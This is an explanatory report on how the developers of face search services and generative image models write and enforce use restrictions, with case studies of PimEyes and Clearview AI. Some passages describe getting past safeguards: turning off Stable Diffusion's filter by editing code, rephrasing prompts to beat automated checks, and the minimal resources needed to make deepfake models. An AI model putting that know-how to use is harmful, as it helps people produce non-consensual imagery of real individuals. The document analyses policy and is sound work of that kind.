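# Use restrictions on face recognition and generative AI tools: what happened when developers tried to enforce them

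## How developers limit the use of tools they release

A use restriction is a rule from a tool's developer or host that forbids some uses of the tool. Companies that sell face recognition write such rules, and so do companies that release generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or video on request. A list of forbidden uses is usually called an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Of these developers, 26 forbid disinformation, 26 forbid harassment, and only 7 mention surveillance.

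Some of these rules exist mainly to protect the developer. Meta's license for its Llama models makes users responsible for any claim a third party brings over their conduct. Klyman also found that developers who publish their models for download forbid an average of 24.5 categories, compared with 20 for those who do not. One explanation he offers is that developers have less to lose by adding a prohibition when nobody can enforce it. A written rule is therefore weak evidence that the developer intends to enforce it. To enforce a rule, a developer must be able to find out what people do with the tool and stop them from misusing it. Its ability to do either depends mostly on how it distributes the tool.

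### Face templates and face search

Face recognition software works in three steps, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in a photograph and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then turns those pixels into a list of numbers, the face template. The network has learned from photographs of many people to disregard lighting, pose and age. Finally, a comparator computes a similarity score from two templates, and a high score means the two photographs probably show the same person.

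Checking a claimed identity takes a single comparison, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's template. Face search compares one template with a whole database and returns the closest entries. Each entry carries a name, a place or a web address, so the searcher can learn from a match who a stranger is. With the best software of 2023 and good photographs, 99.9 percent of searches in a database of 12 million police mugshots returned the right person. Accuracy falls sharply when pictures are blurred or badly angled.

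The two tasks can run on the same templates and the same comparator. Face search is sensitive because of the database and the person searching it. A template contains no information about who submitted the photograph or why, so an operator who wants to permit some searches and forbid others has to find that out by other means.

### Hosted models, open weights and fine-tuning

An image or language model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. The developer of a hosted model keeps that file on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone may download it and run it on their own computers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025)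 points out that not everyone can use a published model, because running it takes computing power. This is a real obstacle for the largest language models, but a good home computer can run the popular image models.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of data. For example, a user who wants better pictures of cows can fine-tune the model on pictures of cows. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. For a grid of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is the product of two thin grids, one *d* by *r* and the other *r* by *k*, where *r* is a small number. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the user trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The result is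 a small add-on file that other people can download and use with the same base model.

The same technique produces deepfake models, which are image models that a user has fine-tuned to depict one identifiable person. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) reviewed model descriptions and online tutorials to see what making one requires. The lowest figures they found were 20 photographs of the person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

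### Four means of restriction

Developers restrict use by license, by terms of service, by gating and by takedown.

A license attaches conditions to a copy of the model or code. It binds the person who takes the copy, but it binds later recipients only if it contains a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. Licenses that permit reuse but forbid listed uses are known as responsible AI licenses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of licensed models using the main family of these licenses on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent in January 2024. The developer cannot see what a licensee does on a private machine, so it learns of a breach from a victim or a journalist, or because a company sells the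 forbidden product openly. It can then demand that the licensee stop, or sue, though it is unsettled whether a court would side with the developer.

There is a little evidence on whether such clauses affect how people use the models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular open-weight video models and found four that users disproportionately favored for sexual content. Two of those four and three of the other six have licenses that forbid non-consensual intimate imagery, while the remaining licenses do not mention it. These figures show no visible effect of the clause, but ten models are far too few to settle the matter, and the count covers all sexual content, consensual or not.

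Terms of service govern a running service and bind its account holders. The provider can look for breaches itself because every request passes through its servers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated classifiers, user reports and human reviewers among the company's methods, and warnings and the limiting or closing of accounts among its penalties. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. But users get past automated checks with unusual phrasing, and close monitoring intrudes on everybody else's privacy. Developers also see less of how their models are used when a different company runs the service. Amazon's cloud business offers models from at least seven developers with quite different policies, and Klyman found little evidence that companies hosting other developers' models enforce each developer's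 rules.

Some developers gate their tools, which means they approve users, purposes or places before allowing use. Microsoft, as McDuff and colleagues note, offers its face recognition interface only to customers it manages directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require the company's review and approval for national security and law enforcement work. Approved users must follow the conditions of their approval, and the developer can refuse applicants or later withdraw access. But the developer relies on applicants to state their purpose, and after approval it must either trust them or monitor their use. Screening everyone is also slow. OpenAI once made developers register each application they built on its models, but in November 2022 it dropped the requirement and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Developers can also require approval before a download, as *The Gradient of Generative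 AI Release* (2023) notes, but a single approved user can defeat this restriction by sharing the file.

A takedown removes the tool from a site that distributes it, such as Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub or Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. The host's content rules bind the people who upload. Breaches are easier to spot than under a license because the listing is often public, so a reporter or the person depicted can find it as well as the host can. But only the host can delete the listing, and deleting it does not remove copies that people have already saved. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

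### One request by two routes

Take a user who wants a sexual image of a former classmate and has some of her photographs from social media.

To use OpenAI's image generator, a person must have an account and accept a policy that forbids non-consensual intimate content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes what happens after the user uploads a photograph and types a request. A language model checks the request against the policy and may refuse it. If the request passes, a monitoring model examines the text and photograph together and can stop the process before an image is generated. The same monitoring model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

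OpenAI tested these checks on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, with the model it calls Sunburst, the checks blocked 89.1 percent of the prompts, 10.4 percent led to a harmless picture, and 0.52 percent produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. Compromising pictures of real people also come under a mixed category, where 1.64 percent got through. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and automated labels, and a user who keeps rephrasing might succeed more often. But OpenAI can see the request, the photograph and the account behind each failed attempt, and it can close the account.

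The other route is to download Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI first released with open weights in August 2022. It came with a license that restricted its use and a filter for sexual images, but the filter is separate software that the user turns off by editing a line of code. The user then trains a LoRA on the classmate's photographs and makes as many pictures as he likes. He does all of this on his own computer, so Stability AI receives no request and has no account to close. The license still forbids what he is doing, but nobody else can notice until he shows the pictures to someone, and the first to find out may be the classmate herself.

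Stability AI had to act before release to limit what users could do with its models. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, having filtered sexual images out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for sexual content tied to each generation of the model. They found at least 179,345 results for the first generation, 128 for the second, and at least 300,000 for its successor, SDXL, for which the company seems to have resumed training on such images. Changes in design or fashion may explain part of the gap, but it is very large. Users who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the first version because the company could not recall the copies.

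The routes differ in who runs the computation. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service sees the requests users make. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes a similar distinction between safeguards inside a model, which fine-tuning removes, and controls on the platform around it, which can survive fine-tuning but don't apply when the model is used on a private machine. Hosting doesn't guarantee that restrictions are enforced, because a host may decline to use its powers, as the misuse of xAI's hosted Grok model showed at the end of 2025.

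### Five questions, and what the record leaves out

The same questions can be put to any use restriction, whether it covers a face search site or a military contract:

1. What did the rule say, and whom did it bind?
2. Who could detect a breach?
3. Who could act on one?
4. What did they do?
5. What happened to the forbidden use?

Who can detect a violation and who can act on it are separate questions, because they are often different people. A journalist may find a deepfake model that only the host can delete. What happens to the forbidden use is hardest to establish. It may stop, continue unseen, or move to another tool or host (displacement). If OpenAI bans the user in the example and he turns to Stable Diffusion, OpenAI has enforced its rule without helping the classmate.

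Breaches that come to light make the news, but there is no public record of users who gave up after reading the rule or lost interest after a refusal. A list of known breaches therefore makes restrictions look less effective than they are. Klyman expects that most users don't want to make forbidden content and that companies mostly comply for fear of legal trouble. Both expectations are plausible, but they aren't based on measurements.

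Breaches on private machines also go uncounted, so recorded breaches understate the total. Hawkins and colleagues could count almost 15 million downloads of deepfake models from Civitai, but not the pictures people made with them. Reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but such totals of detected harm don't show how many reports there would have been without any restrictions.

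Companies that host these tools could supply some of the missing information about enforcement, since they see attempted misuse as well as successful misuse. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what developers disclose, gives developers credit for explaining how they identify prohibited users and uses and what they do in response. A single line reserving the right to close accounts does not earn credit. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose much about enforcement.

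The remaining evidence comes from comparisons of use before and after a change, or between two versions of one tool, as with Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues also draw a comparison with online piracy, where a study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although anyone determined could still find the files. They think such obstacles may have a stronger effect on sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill, but nobody has counted how many of these teenagers gave up.

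## PimEyes and the rule to search only your own face

PimEyes is a website where anyone can upload a photo of a face and see where else on the internet that face appears. Two Polish graduates, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, began it as a hobby project and launched it in 2017, according to a May 2021 Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. New owners registered it in the Seychelles in 2020, and Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic, took it over in 2021. The terms of service forbid users from searching for anyone but themselves. PimEyes runs every search on its own servers, so it can check each one.

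### How a search works

*Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) describes how to search PimEyes with a single photograph. The user uploads it, ticks a few boxes to accept the terms and presses the search button. A few seconds later the site shows pictures of similar faces with links to the pages where it found them. The search is fast because PimEyes' programs crawl the web in advance, compute a face template from each face they find, and store the template with the address of the page. The company told CNN in 2021 (*Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*) that it keeps these measurements and not the pictures themselves. It claimed 900 million faces in 2020, and its current home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises more than 10 billion images.

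PimEyes' results contain no names. "We don't identify people," Gobronidze told Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous': Why even Google was afraid to release this technology*. But the linked pages often include them. The CNN reporter ran several colleagues' selfies through the site with their permission, and in multiple cases found the person's name within a click or two.

Laufer and Meineck, in *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, tried the same thing on a larger scale in 2020 for the German news site netzpolitik.org. They took screenshots of 94 members of the German parliament from its television channel, shrank the heads to stamp size and submitted them through the programming interface that PimEyes sold to developers. In under five minutes, PimEyes found other photographs of the right person for 93 of them. Politicians are photographed far more than most people, so this is close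 to a best case. A Frankfurt banker who searched for his own face got only two results, including a picture from an LGBT party eight years earlier, which he had forgotten.

### A rule that followed the press

PimEyes originally had no rule limiting users to searches for their own face. Archived copies found by CNN show that in October 2018 the site told visitors to upload a photo of anyone they wanted to look for, and offered Angelina Jolie and Donald Trump as examples. At the end of June 2020 it still suggested searching for Oprah Winfrey. The founders also ran Catfished, a service that encouraged users to upload pictures from dating profiles to find out more about a "crush".

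That June, the BBC and the blog OneZero reported that stalkers could use PimEyes. Laufer and Meineck then sent the company a list of questions, including one about stalkers. After that, PimEyes added a sentence to its home page inviting visitors to upload their own photo, and it required users to tick a box confirming that the face was theirs. Catfished went offline after another inquiry from the same journalists.

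The rule also gave PimEyes a legal argument. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. PimEyes argued that it identifies nobody, because users upload only their own faces and the site attaches no names. At best, this argument covers the uploaded photograph. To find a match, PimEyes also needs templates of everyone else's faces, and those people have not consented, even if every user follows the rule. Stefan Brink, then the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, told Laufer and Meineck that the company could process such data only with the express consent of the people concerned. By Laufer and Meineck's count, that meant 900 million consents.

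By 2025 PimEyes's terms said that "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited" and called non-compliance "tantamount to violating the law". Gobronidze has described a looser version that also lets users search for people who consent. Under either version, PimEyes relies on the user's word. The company confirmed to CNN in 2021 that it had no way to enforce the policy. Its director, who would not give a name, told the Washington Post that searching for others was users' "own decision to break the rules".

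Hardly anyone else could detect a breach, because the person in the photograph is not notified. Laufer and Meineck pointed out that only PimEyes's operators could prove one, and that the operators said they deleted uploads after 48 hours. PimEyes now says it discards uploads once it has returned the results. Deleting them protects users' privacy but also removes the evidence that a user broke the rule.

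### What the subscriptions allow

Köver reports that a subscription in Germany costs 32.90 euros a month and allows up to 75 searches a day, which comes to 2,250 in a 30-day month. More expensive plans allow 125 a day or an unlimited number. A person might have an innocent reason to search more than once, such as trying photographs from different years, and the daily limit doesn't measure how many searches people actually make. But subscribers also get alerts when a new picture of a chosen face appears, and someone with an alert on their own face has little reason to keep searching by hand.

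The number of alerts is harder to explain if customers search only for their own face. The cheapest plan includes 10 and the most expensive 500. When Laufer and Meineck asked in 2020 why a customer needed 25 alerts, PimEyes answered that several photos improve accuracy, "one from the beach, one with glasses". But they found that a single alert already accepted several photos of the same face.

PimEyes describes its top plan as a tool for "high-volume research" and recommends its service to lawyers, private investigators and security teams. A lawyer might search on behalf of a client who has agreed, but an investigator trying to identify a stranger can't get consent first. The company is therefore advertising to customers whose ordinary work its terms forbid. This marketing suggests what PimEyes expects its customers to do, but not how often they do it, and the company has published no breakdown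 of searches by purpose.

### Searches for other people

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, volunteers who called themselves "sedition hunters" used PimEyes to identify rioters. Conor Nolan, a photo researcher in London, told the Washington Post that one of his first searches led to a suspect's decade-old mug shot. PimEyes told CNN that it knew about such searches and that they violated its terms, but said it could not prevent them because it could not verify who was searching. Its director said that people who had misused the service for a good cause might still "face the consequences". Neither report mentions the company closing any accounts.

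Some of these uses serve a strong public interest. The investigative group Bellingcat used PimEyes to look for a picture of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the German terrorist group Red Army Faction who had long been in hiding. PimEyes subscribers on 4chan, an anonymous forum, had no such justification when they offered to search any photo that others posted. Almost all the photos were of girls and women. One user posted a collage about a schoolteacher that included her driver's license and home address, although it is unclear how much of it came from PimEyes.

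PimEyes also received 2,337 visits from London's Metropolitan Police computers in three months, according to a figure that Wilding and Milmo obtained through a freedom of information request for *Met police computers access 'dangerous' facial recognition search engine*. These were website visits, not confirmed searches, and the force said that officers may not have used the tool. The force then blocked the site on its network, which did more to stop these visits than anything PimEyes is known to have done. The National Police Chiefs' Council advised forces across Britain neither to confirm nor deny using PimEyes, citing the site's bad press. Gobronidze said he knew of no official use by British police, and added that use by any party in the UK was "at their discretion", which is hard to reconcile with terms that forbid searching for other people.

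In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to a pair of Meta's camera glasses and used it to search for strangers' faces, which PimEyes prohibits. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* gave an early account of the project, called I-XRAY. The glasses captured a face, PimEyes found web pages showing it, a language model extracted a name, and public databases supplied a phone number and home address. Ardayfio said they had identified "dozens of people" without their knowledge, according to ID Tech Wire's *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns*. The students meant the project as a warning. They withheld their code and published instructions for getting removed from the databases, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab.

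The case with the largest political effect concerned officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who often wear masks during arrests. Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* describes the method of Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands. An AI tool guesses the hidden part of an officer's face from a screenshot, which according to Skinner must show at least 35 percent of the face. Volunteers then run the generated face through search engines such as PimEyes. Skinner estimated that the group had publicly named at least 20 officers this way. He also said that about 60 percent of the results led to the wrong person's profile, so volunteers verify matches before publishing a name. The project was legal under US law, so the PimEyes terms were one of the few rules against it.

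Marsha Blackburn, who chairs the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Gobronidze on September 17, 2025, quoting the rule and asking how PimEyes was monitoring and enforcing it (Blackburn, 2025). His reply, which she quoted in a second letter on October 31, mentioned "layered controls" and listed as one of the measures that "Users agree to self-search only and legitimate personal use." She then asked how PimEyes verified that agreement, how many accounts it had closed for targeting officers, and how much misuse it had detected on its own.

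### What PimEyes could check

Blackburn also noticed that PimEyes requires people to upload government-issued proof of identity to be removed from its results, but not to search. PimEyes can evidently handle identity documents. John Gunn, the head of a biometrics company, proposed a fix in Biometric Update's 2022 article *PimEyes owner insists on 'ethical use' of facial recognition search site*. The site could ask for a photo ID, have an outside service verify it, and allow searches only for the face on the document. This would add one comparison to each search.

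Gunn works in an industry that sells such checks, and his proposal has drawbacks. Someone looking for intimate pictures of herself may not want to hand her passport to a company that has moved between tax havens. Stored documents can also leak. Arntz (2026) reported in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that another people-finding site, ClarityCheck, had left a database of images exposed. As a milder check that needs no documents, PimEyes could compare the faces that one account uploads and stop an account that searches for dozens of different people. PimEyes would have to keep face templates for a while, and a determined user could open several accounts, but the check would catch the heaviest users.

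PimEyes' "data security unit" flagged uploads of children's photos and men who repeatedly searched for women, according to *Search engine that scans billions of faces tries blocking kids from results* (2023). In October 2023 the company introduced its one known technical limit on whose face a user may search for. Software estimates the age of the face in the uploaded photo and blocks the search if it appears to be a child's. By then PimEyes had banned more than 200 accounts over searches for children, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023), and it exempted human rights organizations that work on children's issues.

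Gobronidze said the block worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers. The New York Times found that the angle of the photograph also affected accuracy. Such errors are to be expected, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look alike, and a stricter setting would block more adults. Gobronidze said the block had been planned since 2021, but PimEyes fully deployed it only after a Times article on AI threats to children, according to Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*. The timing was similar to that of the original rule.

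Gobronidze told Allyn that the abuse was overstated, since the site's detection tools had intercepted only a few hundred cases. That count is weak evidence of how much abuse there is, because the system cannot distinguish a man who uploads one picture of his former partner from a man helping his sister find fake profiles. PimEyes was also handling about 118,000 searches a day in 2023, or some 43 million a year.

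### "The person is the stalker"

Gobronidze's general defense, which became a netzpolitik.org headline in 2022, is that the person is the stalker, not the search engine. Before he arrived, the company had made a similar argument to CNN, saying that harassers would break the law even without PimEyes and that their victims can use the site too. The defense has some merit, since stalkers are responsible for stalking and people do find stolen or intimate pictures of themselves through face search.

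The help for victims is less reliable than the advertising suggests. Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, found photographs of her past sexual exploitation on PimEyes. She paid for a removal plan and later used the free opt-out, and the company told her the results were gone. Weeks later, the New York Times searched for her face and got about 100 results. Gobronidze replied that the opt-out blocks only pictures very similar to the one submitted, so people should send several.

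The anonymous director's comparison with a car and a plate, which people can use to hurt someone, is also weak. A carmaker does not drive its customers' cars, but PimEyes performs each search itself and can refuse the customer. Gobronidze told Allyn that PimEyes blocks access from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that governments would use it against protesters. The company has therefore accepted that it should prevent a foreseeable misuse, and it is difficult to see why the same reasoning would not apply to stalkers.

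### Complaints and regulators

Brink's office opened proceedings in May 2021. In its announcement, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021), it gave PimEyes four weeks to explain its safeguards against misuse and the legal basis for its database. By then, PimEyes had moved its registered office from Poland to the Seychelles.

In November 2022 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, that PimEyes was unlawfully processing the biometric data of millions of people. The ICO opened a case, decided not to investigate formally, and closed the case on March 23, 2023 with "no further action". In May 2024, after the news about the Metropolitan Police, campaigners asked the ICO to look again (Privacy International, *Joint letters to the Information Commissioner and Commissioner of the Metropolitan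 Police*). In December 2025 the ICO was still refusing to release its correspondence about PimEyes.

Gobronidze told Blackburn that authorities had "identified no violations" of data protection law after full cooperation. Her quotation doesn't name the authorities. He may have meant the British one, which closed its case without a formal investigation and so did not find that the company had obeyed the law.

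Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority closed the case in November 2025. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority considered the company's conduct illegal but sent it only an "information letter", on the grounds that PimEyes is based in Dubai and doesn't answer inquiries. Over those five years, the company had also given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

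On April 30, 2026, noyb, an Austrian privacy organization, filed suit against the authority with Marx as the claimant. The Chaos Computer Club supports the case (kantorkel, 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*). noyb is asking for enforcement that doesn't depend on a reply from Dubai. The authority could freeze the company's funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or proceed against Gobronidze personally. The authority may be right that some of these measures would fail, but it closed the case without trying them. If the suit succeeds, the authority would only have to reconsider the complaint, so the ruling would not directly affect PimEyes.

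Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban concerns how the database is built, so it applies no matter whose face a user uploads. Köver thinks PimEyes very probably falls under the ban, though no authority has ruled on this. The company advertises more than 50 million index updates a day, which suggests that it is still expanding its database.

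At first Germany had nobody to enforce the ban. In summer 2026 the government gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which can demand documents and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. By October it had received one complaint about PimEyes. It told Köver that it does not comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may already be investigating, but PimEyes remained online and on sale. The German cabinet has also proposed letting federal police search for faces on the open internet. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition* fear that this could lead to contracts with PimEyes or similar companies.

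### Google's decision and the rival services

Google could have built such a service years earlier. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on face recognition, told Allyn that Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, said in 2011 that face search was the one technology Google had developed and decided to hold back. His reason was that it was too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's. Privacy law probably influenced the decision too.

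Withholding a tool is much easier than enforcing a rule about its use, because there are no users to watch. But it also denies the tool to people with good reasons to want it, such as a blind person who wants to know who is in the room, and it doesn't bind other companies. By 2016 the Russian service FindFace was matching strangers' photographs to profiles on the social network VKontakte, and people used it to identify and harass sex workers. FindFace later closed to the public and now serves businesses and governments. PimEyes opened in 2017. Google's restraint may have delayed public face search by some years, but other companies didn't need Google's software to build it.

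PimEyes now has many competitors. Silverman (2025), in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, surveyed nine services, including Lenso.ai, ProFaceFinder and Faceagle. Several openly offer searches for other people. The main heading of FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* is "Find People Online by Photo", and the company sells search credits and a programming interface. A smaller site, FaceSearch, offers 2,500 searches for $50 a month. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid stalking and harassment and require users to have the necessary "rights and permissions", a vaguer condition than the one PimEyes sets. A skilled programmer doesn't need any of these services. After the Capitol attack, one data scientist used free software to extract faces from more than 40,000 videos posted on the social network Parler.

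If PimEyes began to check identities, a user who wanted to find a stranger could move to FaceCheck.ID within minutes. Some would not bother, but there is no way to tell how many because PimEyes has never checked identities. A ban on the databases would legally cover all these services. But some don't disclose their owners and one operates from Iran, so a European regulator would face the same difficulty that Hamburg reported with Dubai.

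## Clearview AI and access reserved for police

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017 by Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, offers much the same face search as PimEyes, but only to law enforcement and other government customers. Clearview chooses its customers and runs every search on its own system, so it can tell who is searching far more easily than PimEyes can. But it doesn't see what police do with a match. It also built its database by ignoring other companies' use restrictions.

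### Websites that forbade scraping

Clearview gets its photographs by scraping, which means its programs copy them from public web pages. Romano points out that Facebook and other social networks prohibit scraping in their terms of service. The networks sent letters to Clearview only after the New York Times wrote about the company in January 2020.

Within about a week, Twitter, now X, wrote to Clearview telling it to stop scraping its site and to delete everything it had already collected, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Twitter, Google, Venmo & Facebook ask Clearview to stop mining their data*. *YouTube, Venmo demand AI firm stop taking facial data from sites* (O'Brien, 2020) reports that YouTube and the payment service Venmo followed in early February. A YouTube spokesman said its terms "explicitly forbid collecting data that can be used to identify a ...".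 LinkedIn also sent a letter. Accounts of Facebook's response differ. Axios' *Tech giants hammer facial recognition startup* (2020) says it sent a cease-and-desist letter, whereas the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that it sent no formal one. Facebook first asked about Clearview's practices and later demanded that the scraping stop.

Ton-That answered that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, gave his company a right to public data. No lawsuit by any of these platforms has come to light, so his claim remains untested against their terms. Venmo told Global News that it tried to block scrapers. Blocking can slow further copying, but it does not remove the photographs Clearview already has.

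Clearview's database held about 3 billion images in early 2020. In May 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited the company's claim to more than 10 billion face templates, according to PetaPixel (2022). Vlačihová reports in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") that the database held more than 60 billion images by May 2025. That is about twenty times its size when the letters went out. Clearview also collects from news sites and public registers, so the totals don't show how many of the new images came from sites that had objected. But Vlačihová lists Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube among its sources, and nothing suggests that the letters slowed the database's growth much.

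### Who may search

In early 2020 Clearview was marketing its app to law enforcement, and more than 600 agencies, including the FBI, were using it. That February an intruder obtained the company's client list. Using the list, BuzzFeed News reported that private firms also had accounts and that many users were on free trials.

Later litigation supported part of this account. According to Judge Hamilton's opinion in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), Clearview's customers originally included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. One customer, the department store chain Macy's, became a defendant. The plaintiffs also alleged that Clearview had given access to political allies, including certain members of Congress. Gizmodo reported that Clearview offered police officers free trials without their departments' knowledge, so some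 police use was outside official control.

In 2021 Clearview committed to serving only law enforcement, and it had a legal reason to do so. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to obtain consent before they collect a person's face template. Each violation can cost a company $1,000 if it was careless, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. For a database of billions of faces, those damages could bankrupt almost any company. But BIPA exempts contractors working for government agencies, and Clearview told the plaintiffs in the main Illinois case that it now operated under an exemption.

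The ACLU and five other groups had brought that case in May 2020. They settled two years later, without any admission by Clearview. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) forbids Clearview to give the following groups access to its database, whether paid or free:

| Who | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|
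| Private companies and individuals, unless BIPA permits it | Whole United States | Permanently |
| Government employees not acting in their official capacity | Whole United States | Permanently |
| State and local agencies, including police, with their employees and contractors | Illinois | Until May 11, 2027 |
| Private companies, even where BIPA would permit it | Illinois | Until May 11, 2027 |

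Clearview may still sell to federal agencies, including those in Illinois, and to state and local agencies outside Illinois. It may also serve these agencies' contractors. The permanent ban lapses if a change in the law would allow private access.

The deletion clause in the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* is even weaker. Clearview agreed to delete the face templates from the period when it served private customers, once other lawsuits no longer required it to keep them. But it could compute new templates from the photographs if it was operating under a BIPA exemption at the time, and the plaintiffs acknowledged that it would do this or already had. Illinois residents can block their faces from search results, but must first send Clearview a photograph. For five years Clearview must also filter out pictures taken or uploaded in Illinois, though the filter works only on pictures that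 carry location data.

Clearview's lawyer, Lee Wolosky, called the settlement "a huge win" and told Biometric Update that the company would make no changes to its business model. He had a point, since Clearview had already given up private customers. The ACLU gained a court order that keeps Clearview from taking them back if a retailer makes a good offer.

Outsiders know little about whether Clearview complies with the settlement. The agreement requires no audits or reports to the court, and only the parties can enforce it. The plaintiffs would have to learn of a forbidden customer from a leak, a lawsuit or the customer itself. Judge Hamilton wrote in July 2026 that Clearview's customers have included only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement, if not earlier. No public evidence contradicts him, but he was giving the background to a different dispute and had no reason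 to audit the customer list. Clearview does have a strong incentive to comply, because the plaintiffs' promise not to sue again depends on it.

### What immigration agencies may search for

The settlement limits who may search but not the official purposes of a search. Any limits on purpose would be in the contracts. In September 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay $3.75 million for Clearview's software, 404 Media reported. The contract named two purposes: identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases, and investigating assaults on officers. The scope of the second purpose depends on what ICE counts as an assault. In February 2026 Wired reported that Customs and Border Protection would pay $225,000 for a year's access, for "tactical targeting" and the analysis of networks. That description seems broad enough to cover almost any search by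 a border agency.

There is some evidence that ICE restricts access to Clearview internally. In *Clearview stories*, Cushing and Masnick describe a leaked list of tools available to ICE staff, apparently from 2024, which 404 Media published in July 2026. The list includes Clearview and notes that a unit called "CIEU" controls access and grants it "under specific circumstances", which it doesn't explain. This suggests that not every officer could open the app, but it doesn't show whether those who could kept to the purposes in a contract. Without search logs, outsiders can't compare the searches with the contracts.

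Other agencies' use of Clearview has also become public late. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations, but its records show that the software was operational there months earlier. Nashville's airport police have used Clearview since May 2020, but Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* reported this only in September 2026. Neither case is evidence of a forbidden use, but both show that an agency can search faces for months or years before anyone outside it can ask why. In early December 2026, House Democrats put such questions to Clearview and 11 other Department of Homeland Security contractors, according to IBTimes UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions*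 (2026).

### A lead or an identification

Police have good reasons to want the tool. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (October 2026) announced that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force had located 34 missing children and teenagers. Ukraine has used Clearview to identify Russian soldiers and look for hostages taken across the border, according to GZERO's *Your face is all over the internet*. The trial judge in the American class action, though unsympathetic to the business, noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. These are individual successes, the first reported by Clearview itself, and they don't show how often a search leads police to the right person.

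To address the risk of error, Clearview says its results are investigative leads that "should not be solely relied upon for making an arrest", as quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. This limit makes sense because the software searches tens of billions of images for the most similar faces, and if the suspect's own face isn't there, the best result may be a stranger who looks like him. An officer who compares the two photographs will see a resemblance, because the software chose the stranger for looking similar. To test the lead, the officer needs evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone or bank records.

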